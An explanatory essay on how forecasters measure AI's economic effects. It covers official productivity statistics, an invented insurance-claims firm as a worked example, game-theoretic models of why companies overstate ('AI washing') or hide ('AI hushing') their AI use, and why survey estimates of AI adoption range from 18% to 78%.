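# Private and public signals in forecasting AI's economic impact

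## What firms know about their AI use and how outsiders learn it

Economists, central banks and governments want to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs, productivity and economic growth. Companies hold much of the evidence they need. Managers can see which teams use AI, what the software costs and whether the company has stopped replacing people who leave. Outsiders learn part of this from executives' statements to investors, job advertisements, regulatory filings and survey responses. Companies choose much of what becomes public, so they have already filtered the evidence that forecasters use.

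Forecasters want to know how many companies use AI, how intensively they use it, and how it affects output per worker, hiring and headcount. All of these are harder to measure than they sound. "Using AI" can mean running every invoice through a custom model or asking a chatbot for a slogan once a month. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that the share of companies answering yes to a US Census Bureau survey question rose from 10% to 17% when the bureau widened the question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function. Intensity is even harder to measure, because some workers use AI inside other software without knowing it.

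Most experiments time a single task, such as writing a piece of code, but a company's output per worker depends on many tasks in a row. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, point out that a 10% improvement on one task may raise the company's output by far less than 10% if the bottleneck lies elsewhere. Changes in headcount also have many possible causes. Goldschlag expects companies to get worse at identifying the cause, because the longer a company uses AI, the more other things it will have changed.

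### Why official statistics cannot settle the matter in time

Without company data, the natural place to look for gains in how well the economy turns work and equipment into goods and services is total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is output divided by the combined quantity of labor and capital used to produce it, so its growth is the output growth that extra hours, a more skilled workforce and extra equipment don't explain. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output in US private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding.

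The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes faster, quarterly estimates of total factor productivity (TFP). Companies can get more output from the same people and machines by working them harder, which is no sign of better technology, so the bank's economists subtract an estimate of that effect, called utilization. The result is about the closest official measure of how fast technology is improving. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, updated on August 10, 2026, put TFP growth at 1.1% over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026. Utilization rose by about 1.5%, so the adjusted figure was −0.42%. Two months earlier, the adjusted figure was 0.07% for the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, and the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) quotes that figure.

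Total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated as a residual, so it includes every error in measuring output, hours, capital or utilization. We therefore can't conclude from its slight fall over the summer that AI made the economy worse.

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, looks much stronger. It rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The two measures differ because labor productivity also rises when companies buy more equipment per worker or use their existing equipment more intensively. Li (2026) calculated in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that these two factors supplied 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% annual growth in business output per hour since early 2023. Some of that equipment is AI data centers, so heavy spending on AI can raise labor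 productivity whether or not anyone has yet put it to good use.

Official statistics also arrive late, and more detailed ones take longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its first estimate of labor productivity for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5, about five weeks after the quarter ended. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the annualized figure. Total factor productivity for 2025 came out in March 2026. The breakdown by industry, which a forecaster would need to compare heavy users of AI with light ones, came out in the BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* on November 20, 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended. The Census Bureau's large Annual Business Survey takes even longer. Its 2023 edition asked about AI use in 2020–2022, and the results appeared in fall 2024.

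The quick figures also change after publication. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of annualized labor productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. Earlier in the year, the bureau had lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in a row, which raised its estimates of past productivity growth.

Even if productivity figures were instant and final, forecasters would struggle to see a change of trend in them. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, calls this the recognition problem. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, Williams (2026) explains that year-over-year US productivity growth has swung between −2% and 7%, while the gap between a good era and a poor one is only about 1.5 points (roughly 3% against 1.5%). The White House's economic advisers did not sharply cut their estimate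 of the trend until 1979, years after the 1970s productivity slowdown began. Williams shows that a Kalman filter, a standard tool for separating a trend from short-run fluctuations, would have been about as slow. The filter moves its estimate of the trend by a fraction of each surprise. If that fraction were a tenth, a quarter that beat the trend by 2 points would raise the estimate by only 0.2 points, and it would take a long run of good quarters for the estimate to reflect a boom.

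The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the economy was in a high-growth era at the end of 2025. The estimate is 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. The model also gave inconclusive results on data ending in 1997, when the internet boom was well under way.

The US national accounts have no line for AI, so government economists Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, inferred its effect from differences between industries. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of labor and other inputs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of their work, *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, adds that the result weakens under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.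 Service industries are especially hard to measure because statisticians often infer their output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to do the same work for a lower fee, it may appear to have produced less unless the price index reflects the lower fee.

Industry comparisons have been inconclusive. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that labor productivity in the sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Li, however, compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019 and found that, among the four industries that had adopted AI most, only professional services had clearly contributed more, while information had not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff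 paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the aggregate effect small so far and think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, expects AI to be transformative but said in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026) that nobody knows exactly when.

So a forecaster who wants an answer before the end of the decade has to go and ask the companies, or watch them.

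### One company, from the inside out

Calloway Claims is an invented company that processes insurance claims. It has 1,000 employees and is publicly traded. In January it buys an AI assistant that drafts letters to claimants.

By December, 250 of its 400 claims handlers use the assistant most days. Another 60 employees use chatbots on their own phones without a manager's approval. The scheduling software Calloway has used for years has also gained an AI feature that nobody has noticed. Letters used to take a fifth of a handler's day and now take half as long. This frees a tenth of the day, enough in principle for 11% more claims. But difficult claims still wait for a doctor's review, and the doctors are no faster than before, so Calloway closes only 3% more claims per employee. During the year 30 people leave and managers replace 10 of them, so headcount falls to 980.

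Calloway's executives know what the assistant costs, how many people they employ and how many claims have been closed. They don't know about the AI use on phones or in the scheduling software. They don't know how many of the 20 unfilled jobs are due to AI either, because Calloway also lost a client in the spring. The finance chief guesses half, but she can't compare Calloway with an identical firm that doesn't use the assistant. Even completely honest executives couldn't give outsiders this information.

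Then the executives talk to people who want different things from them.

| Audience | What Calloway's managers tell them | What reaches the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | On a conference call, the chief executive calls AI transformative and expects double-digit efficiency gains | A transcript |
| Workers | At a staff meeting, the head of personnel promises that nobody will lose a job to the assistant | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
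| Regulators | The annual report lists AI among the business risks and gives a headcount of 980 | The report, with no separate figure for AI |
| A confidential survey | The finance chief reports AI use, a 3% gain in output per worker and 10 fewer jobs because of AI | An average over thousands of companies |

None of these people has lied. The assistant did produce a double-digit gain, in principle, on the handlers' part of the work, and nobody lost a job. The labor authorities heard nothing because US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, but not of leaving vacancies unfilled. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal, but Calloway's account would be lopsided even without them.

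The forecaster can reach very different conclusions about Calloway depending on the source. The transcript suggests a gain above 10%, while the layoff records suggest that AI has had no effect on jobs. The job advertisements suggest a collapse in hiring, because Calloway posted 10 vacancies where it would once have posted 30. The finance chief's survey form is closest to the truth, but the forecaster will never see it.

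### Public signals, private signals and the surveys in between

A signal here is evidence about something the forecaster cannot observe directly. A public signal is a statement or record that anyone can read and trace to the company behind it, such as Calloway's transcript, annual report and job advertisements. A private signal is information that a company keeps to itself or shares only in confidence, such as the log-in counts for the assistant or the finance chief's guess about the 20 jobs.

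The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks companies about AI every two weeks. It keeps each company's answers private and publishes totals within weeks, and nobody can trace those totals back to Calloway. The Bureau also withholds figures that might expose individual companies, and Goldschlag found about 28% of the survey's state-level figures missing for this reason. Because her answer stays private, Calloway's finance chief has less reason than the chief executive on a call with investors to polish what she says, though she may still polish it a little.

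The main sources that forecasters use differ in who produces them and who gets to see them:

- In executive surveys, researchers or government statisticians ask managers in confidence about AI and publish the combined answers.
- Earnings calls are the quarterly conversations between a listed company's executives and investment analysts, and filings are the reports that the same company must submit to the securities regulator.
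- Job postings are advertisements for vacancies, which researchers search for mentions of AI skills or for a drop in demand for particular kinds of worker.
- Payroll records list whom companies actually employ and pay, and researchers usually get them, with names removed, from firms that run payrolls for others.
- Layoff announcements include press statements and WARN notices, the advance notices of mass layoffs that US federal or state law requires from larger employers.
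- Confidential reports are accounts that companies give to an official body, such as a central bank, on the understanding that it will not identify them.
- AI developers hold usage data, meaning records of what customers do with their models, and publish parts of it.
- Leaks are internal documents or remarks that reach the public without the company's consent.

### Bias and noise

All of these sources contain errors, which can be random (noise) or consistently in one direction (bias). Averaging reduces noise but does not remove bias.

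Suppose AI has raised output per worker by 3% at each of five companies. Their finance chiefs estimate the gain from memory and answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. These errors are noise, and they cancel out, so the average is still 3%. Now suppose each finance chief also counts gains that the company only hopes to see next year, which adds 2 points to every answer. The average rises to 5%, and asking more finance chiefs who think the same way would not bring it closer to 3%.

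If a single answer is typically off by 4 points at random, the average of *n* answers is typically off by 4/√*n* points, or 0.4 points with 100 companies and 0.04 with 10,000. The 2 points of bias remain at any sample size. If the true gain is 3%, a survey of 10,000 companies would therefore give an estimate of about 5%, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, because that margin covers only random error.

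Companies that don't respond can also bias the survey. The Census Bureau sends each round of the BTOS to about 200,000 companies, and 10 to 15% respond, according to Goldschlag. With 20,000 to 30,000 answers, the random error on the 18% of companies that reported using AI in February 2026 is only about a quarter of a point, if one treats the respondents as a simple random sample. But if, for illustration, only 12% of non-respondents used AI, perhaps because companies with no interest in it are more likely to ignore the form, the true share at a 12.5% response rate would be just under 13%. The survey would be off by more than 5 points, about twenty times its random error, unless the Census Bureau's statisticians could correct for the difference.

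## Why firms overstate or hide their AI use

Calloway's managers described one AI assistant in four different ways without lying. Real managers also have motives to misrepresent their companies' AI use, some to overstate it and others to understate it. AI washing means overstating AI use or investment, including blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. AI hushing means disclosing less AI use or investment than a company actually has. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) traces both to one trade-off. Talking about AI can raise a company's share price and strengthen its market position, but it can also reveal something useful to competitors.

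Economists worked out most of the theory behind this trade-off in the 1980s, with salesmen, doctors and unions in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper, sorts most of it into models where speakers can say anything because nobody can check, and models where they can withhold information but can't lie. Company statements about AI fit both, since an auditor can confirm that Calloway has 980 employees but nobody can confirm that its assistant is "transformative".

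### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, doesn't bind the speaker and can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, an informed speaker sends a message to an uninformed listener, who makes a decision that affects them both. The listener knows the speaker's motives and allows for them. If their interests differ, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more informative the message is.

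Suppose AI use varies evenly across companies from 0 to 100, and each chief executive wants investors to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Exact figures wouldn't be credible, because if investors believed them, a company at 40 would report 50, investors would learn to subtract 10, and the company would start reporting 60. Two vague phrases could be credible, though. Say investors take "some AI" to mean anything from 0 to 30 and guess 15, and take "a lot of AI" to mean anything from 30 to 100 and guess 65. An executive whose company is at 30 wants them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so he is indifferent between the phrases. Executives below 30 do better with "some" and those above 30 do better with "a lot", so nobody gains by lying. If executives wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, up to five phrases could be credible. If they wanted to exaggerate by 25 points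 or more, investors would learn nothing from any phrase.

Even in this mild case, "a lot" covers seven tenths of the scale, so counting the executives who say it would reveal little about how much AI their companies use. If executives instead want the highest possible share price, whatever the truth, every company picks the most flattering phrase and investors learn nothing from it.

### Why silence should give a company away

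Investors can learn far more from what a company tells them if they can check it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, assumed a seller who knows the quality of his goods, can prove it at no cost and can't get away with a lie. The seller may still say nothing, or say something true but vague. Suppose he sells a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

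The argument also applies to AI use. If every company kept quiet, investors would value each at the average, 50. Companies above 50 would then disclose their AI use, which would lower the average of the silent ones to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would disclose next, and so on until only companies with no AI stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a buyer who treats any gap in the sales pitch with "extreme skepticism". The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom also solved a version in which the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favorable one he heard. Earnings calls are similar. If a company has twenty AI projects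 and its chief executive has time to describe three, a forecaster should assume that the other seventeen are no more impressive than the least impressive of the three.

Unravelling is incomplete because companies have reasons to keep quiet other than not using AI, so forecasters would be mistaken to count every silent company as a non-user.

### When disclosure has a price

One of those reasons is proprietary cost, the harm a company suffers when a disclosure helps its competitors or provokes others against it. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the unravelling argument in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of lecture slides, describes his model. A manager learns something about the company's value and publishes it only if doing so gives a higher share price than staying silent would. Publishing lowers the company's value by a fixed amount, so investors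 can't tell whether a silent company's news is bad, or good but not good enough to justify the cost.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a rule for finding the cutoff below which companies stay silent. A company exactly at the cutoff is worth the same whether or not it discloses, so the cutoff minus the cost of disclosure equals the average of the silent companies. Suppose disclosure costs 10 points on the AI scale. If companies below *T* stay silent, their average is *T*/2, so *T* − 10 = *T*/2 and *T* = 20. A company at 15 would be worth 5 if it disclosed but is worth 10 if it stays silent. A company at 30 would be worth 20 after disclosing, so it discloses. A cost of 30 would raise the cutoff to 60, and at a cost of 50 or more no company would disclose.

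Richardson (2001), in a note also titled *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later result that the cutoff falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. Companies should therefore say more about AI as they get better at measuring it. Zhu adds that the proprietary cost may shrink as information ages, which would explain why some news comes late. If so, forecasters may hear about an AI system only once competitors have caught up with it.

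Smith notes that a common criticism of Verrecchia's model is that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on how good the company's news is. With AI it probably does. A company with a few chatbots has little worth copying, while one that has rebuilt its operations around AI has methods that competitors would want to copy and employees who would worry about their jobs. If the cost stays at 10 for companies worth up to 80 but rises to 60 above that, even a company worth 100 is worth only 40 after disclosing. Then, if investors value silent companies at more than 40, every company above 80 will stay silent. This raises the average value of the silent group, which leads more middling companies to stay silent too.

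The cutoff *T* still equals the silent average plus 10, but the silent group now includes the top 20 points of the scale, where the average is 90:

*T* − 10 = (*T* × *T*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*T* + 20)

This simplifies to *T*² + 20*T* − 4,000 = 0, so *T* is about 54. Silent companies average about 44, which is above 40, so the most advanced companies do stay silent.

| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Average of silent companies | Average of disclosing companies | Forecast that counts silence as zero use |
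|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only companies with no AI | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 for every company | Below 20 | 10 | 60 | 48 |
| 10 up to 80, 60 above | Below 54 and above 80 | 44 | 67 | 17 |

The true average is 50 in every row. A forecaster who looks only at disclosing companies overestimates it by 10 points when the cost is uniform and by 17 when the cost rises with AI use. Counting silent companies as non-users is harmless if they are the ones that use AI least, but it causes large errors if they include both the least and the most advanced users.

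The example with the higher cost has more than one possible outcome. If investors believed that only companies below 20 stayed silent, they would value a silent company at 10. Companies above 80 would still be worth more than 20 after disclosing, so they would disclose, and the investors would be right. The same companies, with the same costs, can therefore be open or secretive depending on how investors interpret silence. Every company does at least as well in the secretive outcome, which is some reason to expect it.

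Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with a similar result. In it, good news makes another party more likely to act against the company, and in some outcomes only companies with moderate news disclose it. For competitors, Smith argues, a lot depends on whether one company's good news is good or bad for the others. If Calloway had invented a cheaper way to process claims that nobody could copy, competitors might cut back on hearing about it, and Calloway would gain by telling everyone. But if Calloway reports that an off-the-shelf assistant cut its costs, competitors can buy the same assistant. Many companies buy their AI from the same few developers, so a lot of AI news is probably about gains that competitors can copy.

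There is some evidence that proprietary costs matter in practice. Smith cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, locations and times, and who attribute this to proprietary information. But Smith also cites work showing that these models can't explain how often managers publish bad news. Managers may do so to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits, which the basic models leave out.

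Companies also keep quiet about things that would do them no harm. Dye (1985) set out to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. One explanation, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information. Suppose disclosure is free, but a fifth of companies have never measured their AI use and can't prove that they haven't. Companies with low figures can then hide among them. On the 0-to-100 scale, those below about 31 would stay silent. If half of all companies had never measured, those below about 41 would. This explanation fits AI well because many managers don't know how much AI their companies use. Calloway's executives couldn't report the chatbots on employees' phones even if they wanted to.

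### Speaking to two audiences at once

All of these models have a single audience, but an earnings call has several. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, return to claims that nobody can check, but give the speaker two listeners. One of two things is true, and each listener would act differently depending on which she believed. The speaker cares about the combined effect of both reactions, so his claim is credible only if honesty benefits him overall in either case.

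The table below applies this to a company telling investors and workers whether AI has replaced a lot of work. The numbers are invented, and each is what the company gains by telling the truth instead of the opposite.

| What is true | Investors alone | Workers alone | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has replaced a lot of work | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| AI has replaced little work | −1 | +3 | +2 |

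The company always wants investors to believe that AI has replaced a lot of work and workers to believe that it has replaced little, so neither group should believe what it says in private. In public, a lie that pleases one group does the company more harm with the other than good with the first, so the company does better by telling the truth whether AI has replaced a lot or a little. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants both a high bond rating and low wage demands.

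Mutual discipline works only if investors' reactions matter more to a company when AI has replaced a lot of its work, and workers' reactions matter more when it hasn't. Suppose instead that claiming to have replaced a lot of work always gains a company 3 from investors and loses it 1 with workers, whether or not the claim is true. A company that has replaced little work will then exaggerate, so investors and workers can learn nothing from its public claims.

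Adding a second audience can make someone less honest with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In one of their examples, the writer of a recommendation letter may be less honest if he knows the candidate will read it. Calloway's finance chief might likewise be less honest on her survey form if statisticians published it, because investors and unions would read it too. This is the theoretical case for keeping survey answers confidential.

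### What each audience wants to hear

The desire to impress investors mostly leads firms to overstate their AI use. Ju expects companies that lag in AI to exaggerate to look more advanced, which also helps them raise money. Blaming AI for a layoff can make it look like a sign of progress instead of weak sales. Companies may even pay to impress the stock market. Farrell and Gibbons recall that many US companies in the inflationary 1970s kept an accounting method that raised both their reported profits and their tax bills, perhaps because they wanted investors to see the higher profits.

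Competition gives firms reasons both to hide and to overstate their AI use. They have reason to hide from competitors which tasks they have automated and how. They also have reason to appear strong, because this may deter new entrants, and Ju adds that leading firms may talk up their AI to steer industry standards toward what they do best. These motives suggest that firms will publicize their use of AI but give few details about how they use it.

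Ju also explains how hushing can increase while companies talk more about AI. Pressure from technologically strong competitors makes a company invest more in AI. If the rewards of disclosure are large enough, its talk grows faster than its investment, which is washing. If the company is guarded, its talk may grow more slowly than its investment, or even shrink, which is hushing. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether a company is exaggerating just because it mentions AI twice as often as last year. On balance, Ju finds that the pressure leads to washing.

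Workers and unions give companies a reason to understate their AI use, at least where the claims are about replacing people. They may also lead a company to say nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If each would rather stay and hope than leave, the boss keeps both by telling them nothing. A company that plans to automate one of its two offices has the same reason not to say which. Job applicants give companies a reason to disclose more, because a company that wants to hire AI engineers has to describe the work.

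Depending on the business, customers can give a firm a reason to overstate its AI use or to hide it. Calloway's clients are insurers, and some may want a supplier that looks modern. Others may worry about mistakes in letters to their policyholders, or ask for a lower price once they learn that a letter takes half as long to write. A company can avoid such price requests by presenting AI as a way to improve service instead of a way to cut labor costs.

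Regulators do more to discourage companies from exaggerating their AI use than from hiding it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, took action against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI. According to Ju, the SEC pays little attention to AI hushing. A lawyer reviewing a chief executive's script therefore has more reason to cut a boast than to ask for a missing detail.

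### Hard to check and easy to get wrong

The unravelling argument only works if outsiders can verify firms' claims, and Ju gives several reasons why they usually can't verify claims about AI. The technology is complex and intangible, it changes quickly, and nobody agrees on what counts as AI. Grossman used the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A patient can't check this, mainly because nobody knows exactly what "best" means. "AI-powered" has the same problem. Calloway could make a more precise claim, that 250 of its 400 claims handlers use the assistant most days, but only its own log-in records would confirm it. Forecasters most want to know whether AI raised output per worker, and no record could confirm that without an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI.

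Many wrong statements about AI are honest mistakes. Two managers with identical software can give opposite answers about whether they use AI if only one counts the AI feature in the scheduling program. The Census Bureau's adoption figure jumped for much the same reason when the bureau widened its question. Managers also mistake a gain on one task for a gain in the whole company's output, as Calloway's chief executive did.

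Sincere optimism can also lead managers who have announced an ambitious AI plan to describe results they hope for next year as if they had already achieved them. Ju suggests that some justify the exaggeration to themselves as a loan against the future, expecting it to attract the money the company needs to make its claims true.

Public statements about AI can also be too optimistic when no manager is biased. Milgrom analyzed the winner's curse in auctions, in which the winning bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value, even if bidders' estimates are right on average. Buying AI can work the same way. Suppose the five finance chiefs whose guesses ran from 1% to 5%, around a true gain of 3%, had made those guesses before buying the software. If only those who expect at least 4% buy it, the buyers expect 4.5% on average. Because the buyers are the ones who then talk to investors about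 AI, investors hear an average estimate 1.5 percentage points too high, even though the five guesses were right on average.

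## Executive surveys

Managers have less reason to mislead a confidential survey, but they can still be optimistic, badly informed or confused by the question. Forecasters rely on executive surveys anyway, because hardly anyone else asks companies directly how AI has affected their output and headcount. Survey estimates of the share of companies using AI also differ widely, with figures as far apart as 18% and 78% for the end of 2025.

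### How the Census Bureau runs its survey

The sampling frame for the BTOS, the list from which the U.S. Census Bureau picks businesses to contact, is the bureau's own register of businesses with employees, minus farms, railroads, religious organizations, government bodies and a few others (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Each year the bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses, taking the same percentage from each industry in each state. It divides them into six groups of about 200,000 and contacts one group every two weeks, so it contacts each business every 12 weeks.

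The register is always a little out of date. The sample for July 2025 to July 2026 came from the 2023 register, so it couldn't include a company founded in 2024. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, cites research in which younger companies are active users of AI, so leaving out start-ups probably lowers the measured rate slightly.

Anyone who opens the bureau's email can answer the survey, from the owner of a bakery to an accounts clerk at a bank. Allen reports that about 10–11% of respondents in late 2025 chose "do not know" when asked about AI. The bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the percentage of companies that use AI. Excluding them would raise that percentage from 18% to about 20%.

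Answering the U.S. Census Bureau's business survey is voluntary. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, federal law requires it to keep the answers confidential, and it may not reveal which companies responded.

Most companies don't respond, so the bureau lets those that do stand in for similar ones that don't. If it contacts 1,000 small restaurants and 100 reply, each reply counts for ten. (The real calculation has two steps, one by state and size and one by industry and size.) This works well if law firms answer more often than restaurants, but it doesn't help if restaurants that use AI answer more often than those that don't. The bureau also sorts companies into only three sizes for this calculation, and the largest starts at 20 employees, so a company with 25 workers can stand in for one with 25,000.

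### Two changes of wording

The bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. In November 2025, it widened the question from production to any business function, and the share answering yes jumped from 10% to 17%. According to Allen, the rate rose by about half in professional services but more than doubled in manufacturing, presumably because manufacturers use AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

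European data had already suggested that the old question was too narrow. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes a survey, coordinated by the EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, that asks companies whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Among EU companies that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales and only 21% use it in production, so the share of companies using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production.

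If the same ratio held in the US, where 10% of companies used AI in production in October 2025, about 45% would have used it for something. When asked the reworded question, 17% reported using it, so the new wording closed only about a fifth of the gap. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that the rest comes largely from the list. A manager may think only of a chatbot when asked about "artificial intelligence" but remember the software that transcribes her meetings when she reads "speech recognition". American companies that use AI may also be more likely than European ones to use it in production, which would make the 45% too high.

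The second change came in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The bureau also replaced its examples, which had been technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, with new ones that include generative SI for marketing, product design or coding. The new wording and the new examples could each affect the answers.

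So far there is little sign that the new name of the Census Bureau's survey has put respondents off. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% of companies using AI in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The bureau asks a different group of companies each time, so the fall to 24.2% may only reflect the change of group. The group that reported 24.2% had reported 21.8% twelve weeks earlier, and the group that reported 25.0% had reported 22.4%. Those gains of about 2.5 points are larger than most groups' 12-week gains in the first half of the year.

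### Why estimates range from 18% to 78%

Three surveys supply most of the figures that forecasters quote for the end of 2025. The BTOS found that 18% of companies used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which polls individuals instead of companies, found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Its question covers only tools that produce text, images, audio or video. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among executives, produced the 78% figure.

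The 78% in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is weighted by employment, although the paper describes it as a share of firms. Allen explains that the figure approximates the share of the labor force working at companies that use AI. Counting each company in the sample once gives 69%.

Firm-weighted adoption is the share of companies that use AI, and employment-weighted adoption is the share of workers employed by those companies. The two differ greatly because most US companies are small, but most US workers are at large ones. According to Allen's figures, 95% of companies have fewer than 50 employees and employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employees employ 56%.

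Willison's chart of BTOS results by company size, up to October 2026, shows how much the choice of weighting matters. About 23% of companies with fewer than 50 employees used AI, against 28% of those with 50–99, 34% of those with 100–249 and 41% of those with 250 or more. The average of these rates is 23% when weighted by the number of companies and 34% when weighted by employment.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Kathryn Bonney and other Census Bureau researchers, uses extra AI questions that the bureau put to the whole sample of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in the winter of 2025–26. It estimates that 18% of companies use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

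| Survey | What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Companies | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| BTOS | Companies, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's executive survey | Companies in the sample | Nov 2025 | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed's executive survey | Companies, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | 78% |

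Allen thinks sampling and weighting probably account for a considerable share of the gap between the BTOS and the executive survey. The 32% figure, which he doesn't use, is evidence against this, because weighting moves the BTOS estimate by 14 points and leaves 46 points unexplained. The executive survey's larger share of big companies doesn't explain why 69% of its sample uses AI either. If the companies in that sample used AI at the BTOS rates for their size, only about 30% would use it, even at October 2026's higher rates.

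So most of the gap must come from the questions, the respondents or the companies that agree to take part. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counts a company as a user if its executive ticks any of them. An executive whose marketing team once made a picture with AI could reasonably tick "visual content creation". The same company might answer no on the BTOS, which for two years asked only about AI in production and may have led respondents to think of more substantial uses.

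Survey results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that BTOS respondents are often not executives and may not know what their company does with AI. The Atlanta Fed recruits its panel by telephone, confirms each person's job and does not pay participants. About 70% of the panel are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They know more about company policy than junior staff do, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

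Other estimates are higher still or measure something else. In *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's comparison of adoption measures, Benaich (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Yotzov and colleagues classify an earlier McKinsey survey as a paid internet survey and warn that such surveys attract impostors, who in some cases make up more than 80% of the supposed executives. Benaich also reports that 56% of the business customers of Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers aren't a random sample.

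Differences in definition can't fully explain the gap between the two surveys. If 41% of workers use AI for their jobs, at least about 41% must work at organizations where somebody uses it, yet the employment-weighted BTOS figure is 32%. The surveys don't cover quite the same workforce, since the BTOS leaves out government. Even so, the BTOS probably misses some AI use.

The BTOS is still very useful to forecasters because a roughly constant error doesn't distort the trend. With the question unchanged, its AI use rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The executive survey better indicates how many workers could have AI in their workplace, and Allen treats its estimate as an upper bound.

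### What executives expect

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Across the four countries, 69% of companies used AI. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own company over the past three years.

Executives expect much more from AI over the next three years. On average, they forecast that it will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. US executives expect a 2.3% productivity gain and a 1.2% cut in employment. Their expected productivity gain is about 0.8 points a year, roughly half the difference between a good and a poor era for US productivity growth.

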